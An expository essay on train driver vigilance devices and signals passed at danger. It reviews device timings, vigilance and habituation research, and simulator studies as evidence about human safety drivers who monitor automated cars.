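# Train driver vigilance devices and signals passed at danger as evidence about people who monitor automated vehicles

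## Dead-man controls, vigilance devices and signals passed at danger

A vigilance device is a timer in the cab of a train. It requires the driver to respond at intervals, usually of a minute or less, and brakes the train if the driver doesn't. It developed from the dead-man control, a pedal, handle or switch that the driver must hold in position and that brakes the train when released. Railways rely on both because one person often has sole charge of several thousand tonnes for hours in which little happens, and nobody else can see whether that person is awake.

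Developers of automated cars employ safety drivers in a similar role, to watch the car during testing or early service and take over if it makes a mistake. Railways have been checking on lone drivers for roughly a century longer than these developers have, and investigators have examined many of the accidents in which the check failed. Most of their evidence comes from people who drove their trains by hand, so applying it to safety drivers requires some allowance for that difference.

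### Driving, stopping and signals

A train driver controls speed with the throttle and brakes but does not steer, and much of the skill lies in knowing the route. Aboukhalil (2006), in *Systems Approach to the Design of Locomotive Fatigue Management Technologies*, describes how drivers train at length on a particular line until they have a mental model of its gradients, curves, landmarks and speed limits, and a plan for keeping to time. They update the model using written orders, radio messages and the view ahead. Drivers need it because they must often start slowing down before they can see the sign or signal they are slowing for.

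Trains need long distances to stop because they are heavy. *Coal Train Collision*, Sargeant and Hobbs's inquiry into a 1997 accident at Beresfield, New South Wales, describes a loaded coal train with three locomotives and 72 wagons that was 1,320 metres long and weighed 7,596 tonnes. With emergency braking from 63 km/h on level track, it was predicted to stop in 47 seconds and 579 metres, including a 10% allowance in the distance. A car at that speed needs a few tens of metres. Rain or fallen leaves on the rails increase a train's stopping distance further. A train driver who waits to see an obstruction round a curve, or in the dark, will usually see it too late to stop.

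Signals solve this by giving the driver information about track that is still out of sight. On the line at Beresfield, each automatic signal showed green for clear, yellow for caution or red for stop. Trains worked the signals through track circuits, which detect a train on a length of rail. When a train passed a green signal, the signal turned red and stayed red until the rear of the train was a safe distance, called the overlap, beyond the next signal. It then turned yellow, and later green once the next signal was no longer red. The circuits were designed so that a fault would turn the signal red.

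A driver catching up with another train comes to a green signal, then a yellow, then a red. The yellow matters most for braking because it tells the driver to be ready to stop at the next signal. At Beresfield, two successive signals were 1,404 metres apart, which gave the coal train ample room to stop if its driver acted on the yellow. A driver who misses the yellow and reacts only to the red may be unable to stop in time.

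A signal passed at danger (SPAD) occurs when a train passes a stop signal without authority. It is not a SPAD if a signaller permits the driver to pass a red signal, for instance because the signal has failed. The category still includes both a train that runs through a red signal at full speed and one that slides a few metres too far on wet rails, which the overlap (the track kept clear beyond the signal) is designed to allow for. The driver may have misjudged the braking, mistaken another track's signal for their own, or not looked at all. A count of SPADs is therefore a poor measure of inattention unless someone has investigated the cause of each.

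### From two people in the cab to one

Steam locomotives carried a fireman to stoke the boiler, and he could almost always stop the train if the driver collapsed. Electric trams and metro trains needed no fireman, and in the early twentieth century operators began to run them with one person at the front. The dead-man control replaced the fireman as a safeguard, but only for cases in which the driver lets go of it.

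In the American locomotives that Aboukhalil describes, the driver keeps a foot on a pedal throughout the journey. If the foot comes off, a whistle sounds. If the driver ignores the whistle for more than seven seconds, the engine drops to idle and the brakes apply fully until the train stops. Railway engineers call this a penalty brake, and a driver who wakes up during it cannot cancel it.

A pedal can stay down without a capable driver. An unconscious driver may slump forward with a leg still pressing on it. Drivers can also weigh it down with a brick, and may want to because hours of constant pressure tire the leg. Germany's early Sifa (short for *Sicherheitsfahrschaltung*, "safety driving circuit") had the same weakness. According to Gandolfo's Hamburg engineering thesis, *Sicherheitsgerichtete Entwicklung und Sicherheitsnachweis eines bahntechnischen SIL3-Systems* (2025), a pre-war version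 still used after the Second World War only had to be kept pressed, with no periodic release, so it did not reliably protect against a driver collapsing.

A brick can hold a dead-man pedal down, so vigilance devices require the driver to change the control's position. In France, the VACMA system made drivers release and press the pedal periodically. Aboukhalil calls this a more sensitive measure of drowsiness, but an unpopular one because it added to the work of driving. European Union law now requires every cab to have a means of detecting a lack of driver activity, and it counts one unbroken action as a lack of activity after 60 seconds at most (EUR-Lex, consolidated text, 2025).

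### One alarm cycle

The freight locomotives of New South Wales in the 1990s carried a simple vigilance device with a push button, and Sargeant and Hobbs set out its timing in full:

1. The timer starts when the locomotive's brakes release.
2. For 60 seconds nothing happens. Pressing the button in this time returns the timer to zero, and so does firm braking (a brake cylinder pressure above 300 kilopascals).
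3. After 60 seconds without either, a light begins to flash on the driver's console.
4. If nobody presses the button, a bell joins the light 17 seconds later.
5. After 17 more seconds the device applies the air brakes on the locomotives and all the wagons.

The full cycle lasts 94 seconds. Pressing the reset button at any point before the brakes go on restarts it, and a driver who presses during the 60 quiet seconds never sees the light. These trains had a crew of two, with one reset button at the driver's seat and another at the observer's. The crew at Beresfield told the inquiry that there was no set procedure for who should press. Usually the person driving did, but the recorder could show only that a button had been pressed, not who had pressed it.

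### The Sifa and the American alerter

The modern Sifa reverses the task, so the driver holds a pedal or button down and periodically lets go. Rail Cargo Group's *Safety driving circuit or the dead man's handle* describes its drivers standing on the pedal for the whole journey and briefly releasing it every 30 seconds. The timings come from leaflet 641 of the International Union of Railways, which Gandolfo reproduces. If the driver holds the pedal for longer than 30 seconds, a horn or buzzer must sound within 2.5 seconds, and the device must cut the traction power and apply the brakes within another 2.5 seconds. If the driver is not pressing at all, the same two steps follow without the 30-second wait, so the design keeps the quick reaction of the old dead-man pedal. All these times have a tolerance of 15%. The device must switch itself on by 20 km/h, and a loss of its electrical supply also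 brakes the train. Once the brakes are on, the driver must work the pedal and perform at least one further action, such as releasing the brake, to regain control.

East Germany's railway used a different device, the Sifa 86. A light came on at random intervals of between 40 and 50 seconds, and the driver had to respond by pressing a button. Random timing makes it harder to press in a fixed rhythm. The driver also had to press again after 400 metres, or 800 metres on vehicles capable of 100 km/h or more, however little time had passed.

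The usual vigilance device in North America is the alerter, which is distinctive because ordinary driving resets it. Early American timers had a short, fixed period, and Aboukhalil reports that the light came on so often that drivers considered the device a nuisance. Manufacturers responded by wiring the timer to the driver's other controls. The federal rule for freight locomotives in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) requires an alerter to have a manual reset and to reset on at least three of six other actions: moving the throttle, moving the dynamic brake handle, moving the automatic brake valve, sounding the horn, sounding the bell, and releasing the locomotive's own brake. On locomotives that entered service from June 2013, a light must come on at least five seconds before the alarm sounds.

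The American interval depends on speed. The rule sets it, within ten seconds either way, by the formula

interval in seconds = 2400 ÷ speed in miles per hour

The formula gives an interval of 48 seconds at 50 miles per hour (80 km/h) and 96 seconds at 25 miles per hour. The train travels two thirds of a mile (about 1.07 kilometres) in either interval. Below 20 miles per hour, the interval is between 110 and 130 seconds. FindLaw's copy of the rule has the same formula. A separate rule covers passenger trains. According to the text at CustomsMobile, it lets each railroad set the timing, provided that the railroad considers its maximum speed and signal system and documents its reasons.

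Automatic resets mean that a busy driver hears few alarms. A driver who constantly adjusts the throttle on a hilly line may hardly ever hear one, while a driver holding a steady speed across a plain must answer about once every kilometre. The alarms are therefore concentrated in the parts of the journey where the driver has least to do, and where a button press may be the only activity the device detects.

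### Distance before braking begins

These intervals mean more as distances. If a driver becomes incapable of responding immediately after a reset, the train runs on at an unchanged speed through the whole silent interval and then through the warning:

distance = speed × (silent interval + warning time)

A train at 80 km/h covers 22.2 metres per second. If its vigilance device stays silent for 40 seconds and then sounds a warning for 10, the train travels at most 22.2 × 50 metres, or about 1.1 kilometres, between the driver's collapse and the start of braking. If the collapse is equally likely at any moment in the silent interval, on average half of that interval has already passed, and the mean distance is 22.2 × (20 + 10) metres, or about 670 metres. Neither figure includes the stopping distance.

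The same calculation for the devices above, at 80 km/h and in the worst case, gives the following.

| Device | What the driver must do | Longest time before the brakes act | Distance run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead-man pedal (Aboukhalil) | Keep it down | 7 seconds after release | 160 m |
| Sifa, pedal released | Press it again | 5 seconds | 110 m |
| Sifa, pedal held down | Release it briefly | 35 seconds | 780 m |
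| New South Wales button, 1990s | Press it, or brake firmly | 94 seconds | 2,090 m |
| American alerter | Press it, or use another control | 48 seconds to the sound, then a warning time that the rule does not fix | 1,070 m to the sound |

The times for the Sifa and the alerter exclude their permitted tolerances. The times vary widely, and European law allows nearly as wide a range, letting the railway company set the period without activity anywhere from 5 to 60 seconds if it can justify its choice. At 80 km/h, a train travels 110 metres in 5 seconds and 1.3 kilometres in 60 seconds, before any warning. Shorter periods protect better against a driver's collapse but interrupt the driver more often. Even with the 60-second button, the driver had to press it about 480 times in eight hours of running if nothing else reset it.

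None of these distances depends on where the signals stand. The coal train, at 63 km/h, could have run about 1,650 metres during a full alarm cycle and another 579 metres while stopping, on a line with signals 1,404 metres apart. If a driver had collapsed just before a yellow signal, the train could have passed the next signal at red even with the vigilance device working correctly. Leaflet 641 defines the Sifa as working independently of any trackside equipment.

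Other cab equipment does respond to signals. Ahmadi Rad, Hendry and Lefsrud (2021), in *Literature Review on Cognitive Impacts of In Cab Warning Systems*, sort these systems into three generations. The oldest only warn the driver. The next require the driver to acknowledge the warning and brake the train if the driver doesn't, and the most recent also supervise the train's speed. Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) requires an acknowledgement. Automatic train protection goes further and brakes a train that is speeding or about to pass a stop signal, whatever the driver does. The coal train at Beresfield had no alarm for passing a red signal and no equipment to stop it automatically at one.

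### Incapacity, sleep and inattention

A driver can fail to attend to the line for three quite different reasons, and a timer does not detect them equally well.

Incapacity is the simplest case. A driver who has died, fainted or had a seizure will not respond to an alarm, so a vigilance device will stop the train after the delay worked out above. German engineers rate the device against this hazard. Gandolfo's risk calculation defines the device's function as coping with a driver's inability to act, and multiplies scores for the number of people at risk (8), the severity of harm (9), its likelihood (1) and the length of exposure (1.3). The result is 93.6, which puts the Sifa at level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The design requirements that follow say the chance that the device fails to signal a forced stop must be below one in ten million per hour. This is a demanding standard for a circuit,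 but it covers only cases where the driver does not respond.

Sleep is harder to detect. A driver in deep sleep, like an unconscious one, stops pressing the button, so the bell sounds and the brakes apply if it doesn't wake the driver. But a microsleep lasts only a few seconds, and it can begin and end within the silent interval without affecting the timer. The driver may not notice it either. With the New South Wales device, a driver could in principle have slept for a minute and a half, woken to the bell and pressed the button without the train braking. Drowsy drivers may also keep pressing the button, and Aboukhalil reports that some do so even in light sleep.

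A timer is least able to detect inattention in a driver who is awake. A driver who is reading paperwork or thinking about something else can still hear a bell and press a button, and the timer can't distinguish that press from one by a driver who is studying the signals. *The effectiveness of driver vigilance control systems on locomotives* (Haworth, Regan and Larsson, 2000) reviewed the New South Wales device after the Beresfield collision and concluded that crews could operate it "in a largely automatic manner".

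The official names blur these distinctions. Gandolfo lists the European requirement under *Kontrolle der Wachsamkeit*, control of the driver's vigilance, whereas leaflet 641 defines the Sifa's purpose as monitoring the driver's fitness for duty. Sargeant and Hobbs describe the Australian device as both an aid for monitoring alertness and a defence against incapacity. The English text of the European law uses the plainest term, "driver's activity control function", which is also the most accurate because these devices measure only activity.

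### Grades of automation

How much a driver does depends on how much of the driving is automated. The railway industry numbers its grades of automation from 0 to 4. At grade 0 the driver controls the train by sight, with no automatic protection. At grade 1 the driver still works the throttle and brakes, but equipment supervises the train and can stop it. At grade 2 the system drives from one station to the next while a driver in the cab watches the line, usually handles the doors and the departure, and intervenes when something goes wrong. Grade 3 trains have no driver at the front but carry an attendant, and grade 4 trains need no staff on board.

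Grade 2, or supervised automatic operation, is the closest railway counterpart to the safety driver's job, but most of the drivers in the accident reports and surveys worked at grades 0 and 1. They chose speeds and applied brakes, and on American locomotives those actions reset the alerter. When a computer moves the throttle, the driver's use of the controls largely stops providing evidence of alertness, and the device has to depend on the driver pressing the button.

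## What answering an alarm shows about attention

Pressing the button shows that someone in the cab was able to press it. It may also show that the driver was watching the line, depending on how well people keep watch and how they respond to an alarm they have already answered thousands of times. Psychologists have studied both questions since the 1940s, mostly with volunteers at screens rather than drivers in cabs.

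### Watchkeeping and the vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter, describes his experiments. In his Clock Test, people watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare events the vigilance decrement. Later experimenters found it in many other tasks, and the decline was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes.

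Researchers still disagree about why people detect fewer signals the longer they keep watch. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, describes how they use false alarms to investigate the cause. If watchers become less able to tell signals from background, detections fall but false alarms do not. If they start to demand stronger evidence before reporting anything, both fall. Both also fall if watchers stop attending to the display because they are looking away, daydreaming or asleep. These lapses probably matter most on a railway, since a driver who looks at a lit signal can usually see it easily.

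Laboratory watches are much busier than real ones. The National Research Council chapter gives typical rates of 5 to 30 events a minute, or 300 to 1,800 an hour, and the watcher must check each one. Three classic decrement curves in the 2025 review come from tasks with about 30 true signals an hour. Given its speed and the spacing of the signals, the Beresfield coal train would have met a trackside signal every 80 seconds, or 45 an hour, and on a clear line nearly all of them would be green.

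Detection declines more steeply over time when events come faster, so laboratory figures may exaggerate how quickly a driver's attention declines. But people are also worse at detecting rare signals than common ones, so drivers may miss a larger share of unexpected events throughout the journey. The decline also depends on the display. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, tested 48 men on a simulated air traffic radar with ten signals in each half hour. Those watching 4 or 8 targets showed no decline over two hours, while those watching 16 were slower to respond. Driving a train by hand differs from these monitoring tasks because the driver has a plan to follow and controls to work.

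### Habituation and automatic responding

Discussions of cab alarms often use "habituation" for two separate processes. Strictly, habituation is a weaker or slower response to a stimulus after many repetitions. *Nonassociative learning as gated neural integrator and differentiator in stimulus-response pathways* lists the usual criteria. The response declines steeply at first and then levels off. It declines more when the stimulus is frequent and less when it is intense, and it recovers after a pause or when something new happens. According to a list quoted in *A Quantitative Account of the Behavioral Characteristics of Habituation*, some of the decline can last for days or weeks. An experienced driver could therefore begin a shift already partly habituated.

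An automatic response is a practised action made without conscious attention to what the alarm means. It stays fast and reliable even when attention lapses. Schneider, Dumais and Shiffrin (1982), in *Automatic/Control Processing and Attention*, distinguish automatic processing, which is quick and takes little effort but develops only through long practice, from controlled processing, which is slow and effortful but needs little training. Using a fork is automatic, while remembering a telephone number long enough to dial it is controlled.

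The two processes predict different behaviour from a driver who has heard the same alarm many times.

| | Habituation | Automatic responding |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken to answer | Grows longer | Stays short, or shortens with practice |
| Unanswered alarms | Become more common | Stay rare |
| Effect of an unfamiliar sound | Answers speed up again | Little change, since no speed was lost |

If drivers answer the thousandth alarm as quickly as the tenth, that is evidence against habituation, but they could be either fully attentive or responding automatically. To find out which, an experimenter has to measure something other than the answer, such as whether the driver noticed an event on the line.

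In *Evaluation of Habituation to Alerts in Locomotive Cabs*, Ozdemir, Pirooz and colleagues (2024) define habituation as a reduced attentional response and predict that it will slow drivers' responses, but they did not find this slowing in a simulator. Under the same heading, they discuss Italian drivers who pressed a button "instinctively" without taking in what the alert meant. The description does not suggest that these drivers had become slower to press the button. They may well have come to pay less attention to the alert's meaning while still responding as quickly as before, and response times would not detect that change.

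### How alarms train an automatic response

Shiffrin and Schneider (1977), in *Controlled and Automatic Human Information Processing*, observed automatic responding develop. On each trial a volunteer memorised four consonants, watched 20 pairs of letters, each shown for a fifth of a second, and responded if one of the four appeared. The letters to find always came from one half of the alphabet and the rest from the other, so a given letter always called for the same response. Over 1,500 trials, the four volunteers' detection rate rose from just over 50% to about 90%, and their average reaction time fell from about 770 to 670 milliseconds. At first they rehearsed the letters with obvious effort, but after about 600 trials they gradually became unaware of doing so.

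The experimenters later swapped the two halves of the alphabet. The volunteers' detection rate fell below its level when they were beginners. They had first reached 90% after about 900 trials, but now needed about 2,100 to get back to it. They kept making their trained responses after the rule had changed. A comparable slip in a cab is a mode error, in which the driver's response suits a different state of the equipment.

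Practice has this effect only when it is consistent. In other experiments by Schneider and Shiffrin, a letter could be a target on one trial and a distractor on the next. People checked each extra item no faster in the twentieth week than in the second.

A vigilance device is almost ideal training by this standard, because the alarm is frequent and always calls for the same action. A driver who presses a button once a minute does so 1,500 times in 25 hours of running. In interviews for *The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983), about 50 German drivers reported that they could work the Sifa "instinctively" after a couple of days and that it became "second nature" after several months.

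Time on watch impairs controlled processing, which people need for detecting targets that keep changing, more than the automatic processing they develop for consistent targets. In *Control and Automatic Processing During Tasks Requiring Sustained Attention* (1981), Fisk and Schneider found that people's sensitivity to changing targets fell from 0.91 to 0.81 over 50 minutes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sensitivity to consistent targets dropped only slightly. Schneider and colleagues report a similar contrast for alcohol. At a blood level of 0.1%, detection dropped by 9.6% when the targets varied and by 2.2% when they did not. If pressing a button in response to an alarm is as resistant to fatigue as detecting consistent targets, a tiring driver will watch the line less and less well while continuing to answer every alarm.

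Drivers probably also learn to detect red signals automatically to some extent, because a red signal, like an alarm, has a fixed meaning. But they meet far fewer red signals than alarms, and the right response to a yellow signal depends on the speed, the gradient and the distance to the next signal. Drivers also have to be looking towards a signal to see it, whereas they can hear a bell wherever they are looking.

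These features make a vigilance device unlike a vigilance test, despite its name. Peter and colleagues point out that a true test uses faint signals at random times, whereas the Sifa gives unmistakable signals at regular times. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people detect signals more reliably when they are regular, strong and long-lasting, and when they are sounds rather than lights. A bell that rings until the driver responds is therefore about as easy to detect as a signal can be, and a driver who does badly on Mackworth's clock could still answer every bell. Random timing, as in East Germany's Sifa 86, leaves the signal just as obvious and the response just as fixed.

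Answering an alarm automatically does not necessarily mean that a driver is in a trance. *Top-down modulation of unconscious 'automatic' processes* describes Neumann's argument that even automatic processes depend on a person's current intentions and direction of attention. Grier et al. (2003) tried to induce mindlessness with a task in which people pressed a button for every ordinary event and held back only for the rare signal. Detection declined over time, but it also declined in a standard task, and people found both tasks equally demanding and stressful. They concluded that keeping watch is effortful rather than mindless. A driver who answers an alarm and then misses a signal may be trying to watch but worn out by the effort.

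### How much one answer should change a belief

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little an easy test can reveal. Suppose that a driver is attending to the line 90% of the time. Attentive drivers answer 99% of alarms, and drivers who are awake but inattentive answer 95%. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a driver who has just answered was attentive:

(0.90 × 0.99) ÷ (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95) = 0.891 ÷ 0.986 ≈ 0.904

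An answered alarm raises the estimated probability that the driver is attending from 90% to only about 90.4%, because attentive drivers are just 1.04 times as likely to answer as inattentive ones. A missed alarm would be stronger evidence, lowering the probability to about 64%, but on these numbers drivers miss only 1.4% of alarms.

Now suppose instead that the driver is awake 90% of the time and asleep the other 10%. Drivers who are awake still answer 99% of alarms, but sleeping drivers answer only 20%:

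(0.90 × 0.99) ÷ (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.20) = 0.891 ÷ 0.911 ≈ 0.978

One answered alarm raises the probability that the driver is awake from 90% to about 97.8%, and one missed alarm raises the probability that the driver is asleep from 10% to about 90%. The device detects sleep much better than inattention because sleeping drivers usually fail to answer.

The 20% figure is more plausible for deep sleep than for dozing. In the laboratory, Peter and colleagues recorded people rousing briefly from light sleep to operate a Sifa on time. If lightly sleeping drivers answered 90% of alarms, one answer would raise the estimated probability that the driver was awake to only about 90.8%.

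With the first set of numbers, 60 answers in a row would raise the belief in attention to about 99%, but only if each answer were an independent test and the driver's state stayed the same throughout. Neither condition is realistic, because a driver who answers one alarm out of habit will probably answer the next in the same way, and attention can lapse within seconds. The Beresfield train took 80 seconds to travel from one signal to the next, which leaves time for only one or two answers between a missed yellow and the red. Even if they were independent, two answers would raise the belief only to 90.7%.

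### Reasons to keep the alarm anyway

A railway manager could accept all of this and still want a vigilance device in every cab, because an answered alarm all but rules out incapacity. Peter and colleagues doubted that the Sifa monitors attention, but they had "no doubt" that it checks a driver's presence and readiness for simple movements. That may be reason enough to fit one where a single person drives. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the answers as proof of attention and on that basis do without equipment that stops a train at a red signal. The device also puts physical strain on drivers. Older drivers told Peter and colleagues of backaches and leg pains after long journeys, and some blamed years of working the pedal for chronic leg ailments.

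An alarm might also improve attention, even if answering it is a poor measure of attention. Mackworth found that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the vigilance decrement, while urging people to concentrate had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which Jenkins had people watch a Mackworth clock and also press a button when a light occasionally flashed. Without interruptions, they missed more clock signals and reacted more slowly to the flashes as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

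Jenkins also found that people detected the clock signals best when they reacted quickly to the flashes. The speed of an answer may therefore reveal something about attention that the answer alone does not, at least before the response becomes automatic. The vigilance devices described so far do not use response speed.

A cab alarm is a much weaker interruption than those in the experiments. It lasts a few seconds, gives the driver no rest, and is no longer novel after a few shifts. Habituation matters here, because a new stimulus that restores a faded response loses that effect when it is repeated. A driver could keep pressing the button promptly long after the bell had stopped rousing them. In Peter and colleagues' recordings, people often returned to low vigilance between one release of the pedal and the next. Even a brief awakening limits how long a driver can sleep, but it prevents a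 collision only if the driver then looks at the line while there is something to see. Since the alarms are not timed to the signals, the driver may be alert on an empty stretch of track and drowsy again by the next red signal.

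## Laboratory tests of vigilance devices

Testing whether a drowsy person can keep operating a vigilance device requires a separate measure of the person's alertness. Three research groups have tried to get one for conventional devices, which do not set the driver a mental task as some alerters do. A German group recorded brain activity, and two American groups used driving scores and reaction times.

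### The Sifa in a silent room

Peter and colleagues at the University of Marburg used the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In people sitting with their eyes closed, alpha waves (8 to 13 cycles a second) indicate wakefulness. Slower theta waves (3 to 7 cycles a second) indicate drowsiness, and light sleep adds short bursts called spindles.

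Each volunteer sat in a dark, soundproof chamber with eyes shut and worked an original Sifa pedal. The session lasted 160 minutes, which Peter and colleagues judged long enough to make people drowsy without straining them needlessly. The simulator followed the Sifa's usual timing. A lamp came on when the pedal was due to be released, then a real Sifa horn sounded at 85 decibels, and if the volunteer still did not respond, the simulator registered an emergency braking. At the start the volunteers also had to tell apart some uneventful video recordings, which brought everyone to a similar level of concentration. After that they only worked the pedal. The experimenters left out a driving task because they doubted they could make one realistic and could not have told which task a volunteer was concentrating on.

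One volunteer's EEG showed long periods of theta waves, and vigilance fell as far as light sleep. This person kept releasing the pedal at intervals well under 20 seconds and never triggered a warning. In another recording, light sleep continued through the lamp signal and the first moments of the horn. The horn then set off a burst of fast waves, followed by alpha waves. The same sequence appeared when the volunteer released the pedal without any warning, and it began shortly before the foot moved. The alpha waves peaked several seconds after the release.

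The volunteers were therefore waking briefly for each release, not working the pedal in their sleep. Peter and colleagues suggest that the unpleasant horn and the threat of braking train people to rouse themselves in time with the device. An earlier laboratory and field study by the same group, *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device* (Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues, 1977), found that train drivers develop a spontaneous rhythm that lets them work the device correctly at low levels of vigilance. On real trains, most drivers released the pedal every 10 to 20 seconds, well before the lamp was due, so they did not need to hear an alarm.

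The 1983 paper presents selected recordings to show that the method works. Peter and colleagues did not count how often correct operation coincided with low vigilance, and they warned against drawing general conclusions. Later sessions at Marburg compared 12 train drivers who knew the Sifa well with 12 truck drivers who did not. Nine train drivers reached light sleep at least once, compared with four truck drivers, but the train drivers made no major errors, while the truck drivers made three errors that would have braked a train. The train drivers also triggered fewer horn warnings relative to how often they fell into light sleep.

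Practice had apparently taught the train drivers to wake up on time. If so, the Sifa is worst at detecting sleep in experienced drivers, the people it is meant to check. The two groups may have differed in other ways, such as experience of night shifts, so the comparison does not prove that practice made the difference. It still suggests that a railway should not assume that the results of testing a vigilance device on novices hold for its own staff.

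Peter and colleagues also concluded that their volunteers were so drowsy that an adequate reaction to something unexpected was "extremely improbable". They inferred this from the EEG, since nothing unexpected happened in the chamber. Their preliminary experiments in cars are more direct evidence. People drove at night on monotonous roads while working a simulated Sifa. EEG and eye-blink measurements showed periods of low vigilance, and an observer and a camera recorded a marked deterioration in the driving. Even people with no Sifa training continued to work the device satisfactorily. Peter and colleagues summarise these drives without numbers, but the drives are the only experiments in this group in which researchers observed the main task getting worse while responses to the device stayed good.

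A dark, silent room is also far more likely to send someone to sleep than a cab, which has noise, movement and a view. Drivers interviewed by Peter and colleagues said that deep sleep at work was rare but drowsiness was fairly common, especially on fast night trains running for hours at a constant speed. Some described drivers who snored or let their heads drop but still worked the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. They also said that most emergency brakings occurred at low speed or during shunting, when the driver was too busy to attend to the device. Counting emergency brakings would therefore be a poor way to identify sleepy drivers.

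### An American alerter with and without

By contrast, Rohter and Jacobius (1990), in *Test of Alerter/Emergency Braking System* for the US Federal Railroad Administration, measured how well people drove but did not record physiological signs of sleepiness. They feared that extra instruments would interfere with the driving or give unreliable readings in a cab.

Sixteen drivers from the Soo Line, a railroad based in Minneapolis, used a full-size locomotive simulator in Chicago. They watched a film of track they normally worked on, and drove a freight train of two locomotives and 112 cars along 63 miles (101 km) of it. Each driver was to make four runs of about 90 minutes, two on each of two days.

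The alerter was the usual American type, which ordinary driving reset and which required responses more often at higher speeds. It flashed a light, then sounded a siren, and applied the brakes if the driver did nothing for 23 seconds. There was also a foot pedal that rang the bell when pressed lightly, blew the horn when pressed further, and applied the emergency brake when pressed all the way down. The experimenters fitted and removed the alerter and pedal together, so the driving scores don't show their separate effects.

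Rohter and Jacobius had planned to compare drivers who had rested for at least eight hours with drivers who had just come off duty. The drivers' interpretation of the law on working hours made this impossible. The researchers instead counted drivers as unrested if they had spent at least four hours on the job or in a simulator, and most had spent that time in a simulator. These drivers may have been bored, but they had done less than a normal day's work.

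A computer scored each run out of 100, with up to 30 points each for braking, for throttle use and speed, and for the forces between cars, and up to 10 for sounding the horn at road crossings. The average scores were as follows.

| | With alerter and pedal | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Rested | 80.1 | 80.4 |
| Unrested | 79.5 | 80.7 |
| All runs | 79.8 | 80.5 |

The device did not improve the scores, and rest made almost no difference either. Rohter and Jacobius say that all the drivers drove both with and without the device, but the scores in their appendix show that only eight did, while four others had it in both sessions and four never had it. Of the eight who drove both ways, six scored lower with the device, and the average fell by 2.1 points. One driver's drop of ten points accounts for more than half of this fall. Rohter and Jacobius left the statistical analysis to others. A paired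 t-test on the eight drivers shows that chance alone would produce an average difference at least this large about 18% of the time, so there is no good evidence that the device made driving worse.

The score was also a poor measure of attention. Drivers lost 0.3 points for minor speeding and 0.1 points for failing to sound the horn at a crossing. The deduction for seven missed crossings only equalled the difference between the two overall averages. Drivers lost no points for missing a signal, and the briefing told them to treat any signal they couldn't interpret on the film as green. Four hours of work barely changed the scores, so either the drivers were not tired or the scoring could not detect it. Either way, the test was unlikely to detect the benefit of an alerter that restored a tired driver's attention.

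The experimenters planned one event that required drivers to look ahead. In 16 of the runs, locomotives were to approach the train on the same track as it entered the yard at the end of the line. A driver who entered too fast would not have been able to stop in time. Every driver entered at an appropriate speed, with or without the alerter, so this part of the test could not show whether the alerter made a difference.

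Drivers received an average of 14.7 alarms per run when rested and 17.4 when unrested. In both conditions they typically cancelled an alarm within about three seconds, and the brakes never applied automatically. More alarms mean that drivers more often went a long time without touching any of the main controls. Tiredness may therefore have affected how often the alarm went off rather than how quickly drivers cancelled it. This interpretation is tentative because the two averages come partly from different people and some runs ended early.

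The drivers' opinions of the alerter were more favorable than their scores. Of the 14 who commented, 11 liked the light and felt that it did or would help them stay alert. Two were indifferent. The one who disliked it said it would be useless to drivers who did not care about staying awake and a nuisance to those who did. Only four had heard the siren, because the others had always responded to the light.

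The foot pedal had a clearer effect. Six drivers using it took an average of 0.55 seconds to start the bell, horn and emergency brake together, while six others using hand controls took 2.46 seconds. A train at 50 miles per hour (80 km/h) travels about 43 metres in the time saved. But the drivers were responding to an instruction to brake, so the pedal's faster response would help only a driver who had already noticed the danger.

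### Looking for habituation

Ozdemir and colleagues tested whether drivers respond more slowly to an alerter after many repetitions. Nine drivers, with an average of 17.5 years' experience, each drove a simulated freight train along the same 300-mile route for four to six hours. The researchers treated the first driver's session as a trial and analysed the other eight.

A habituated response recovers when something new happens, and the experiment relied on this. The researchers played one of two unfamiliar tones in the cab at random intervals. If drivers were becoming habituated to the alerter between tones, their last response to it before a tone should have been slow and their first response after the tone faster. The researchers also asked the drivers to press a spare button, normally used to call an attendant, whenever they heard one of the tones.

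The drivers could also hear a third tone by accident. The experimenter's laptop played it over the radio as a reminder for the experimenter to act as the dispatcher. Some drivers pressed the button in response, so the researchers counted it as another unfamiliar tone.

| Tone | Times played | Button presses within 15 seconds | Response rate | Average time to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First planned tone | 29 | 25 | 86% | 3.3 s |
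| Second planned tone | 39 | 34 | 87% | 3.2 s |
| Laptop reminder | 89 | 49 | 55% | 4.2 s |

The 55% does not measure how often drivers heard the laptop, because a driver who ignored it may have heard it and correctly decided that it was not one of the test tones. One driver responded to it once in 11 times and another nine times in 10, which suggests that they had different ideas about whether it counted. Drivers also pressed the button for ordinary cab sounds, between one and 16 times each.

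The planned tones are better evidence because the drivers had been told to respond to them. The drivers still missed about one in seven. The researchers studied video of six drivers missing tones of all kinds. In about two thirds of the cases, the driver was busy with something else, such as sounding the horn or writing down an order. In others, the driver's hands were in their lap. The response rate tended to fall as workload rose, but not by enough to rule out chance.

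Ozdemir and colleagues analysed 288 presses of the alerter button. Drivers took 3.66 seconds on average to respond, and none let the alerter brake the train. They averaged 3.52 seconds for the last response before a new tone and 3.75 seconds for the first response after one. The difference of 0.23 seconds was not statistically significant, and habituation would have produced the opposite pattern, with slower responses before the new tone.

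### How much weight the null result can bear

With only eight drivers, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Comparing each driver's average response time just after a tone with their average just before the next gives a 95% confidence interval for the change, from about 0.9 seconds faster to 0.6 seconds slower. The results are therefore compatible with a slowdown of up to a sixth of the usual response time. Three of the eight drivers responded more slowly just before a new tone than just after one, two of them by about a second.

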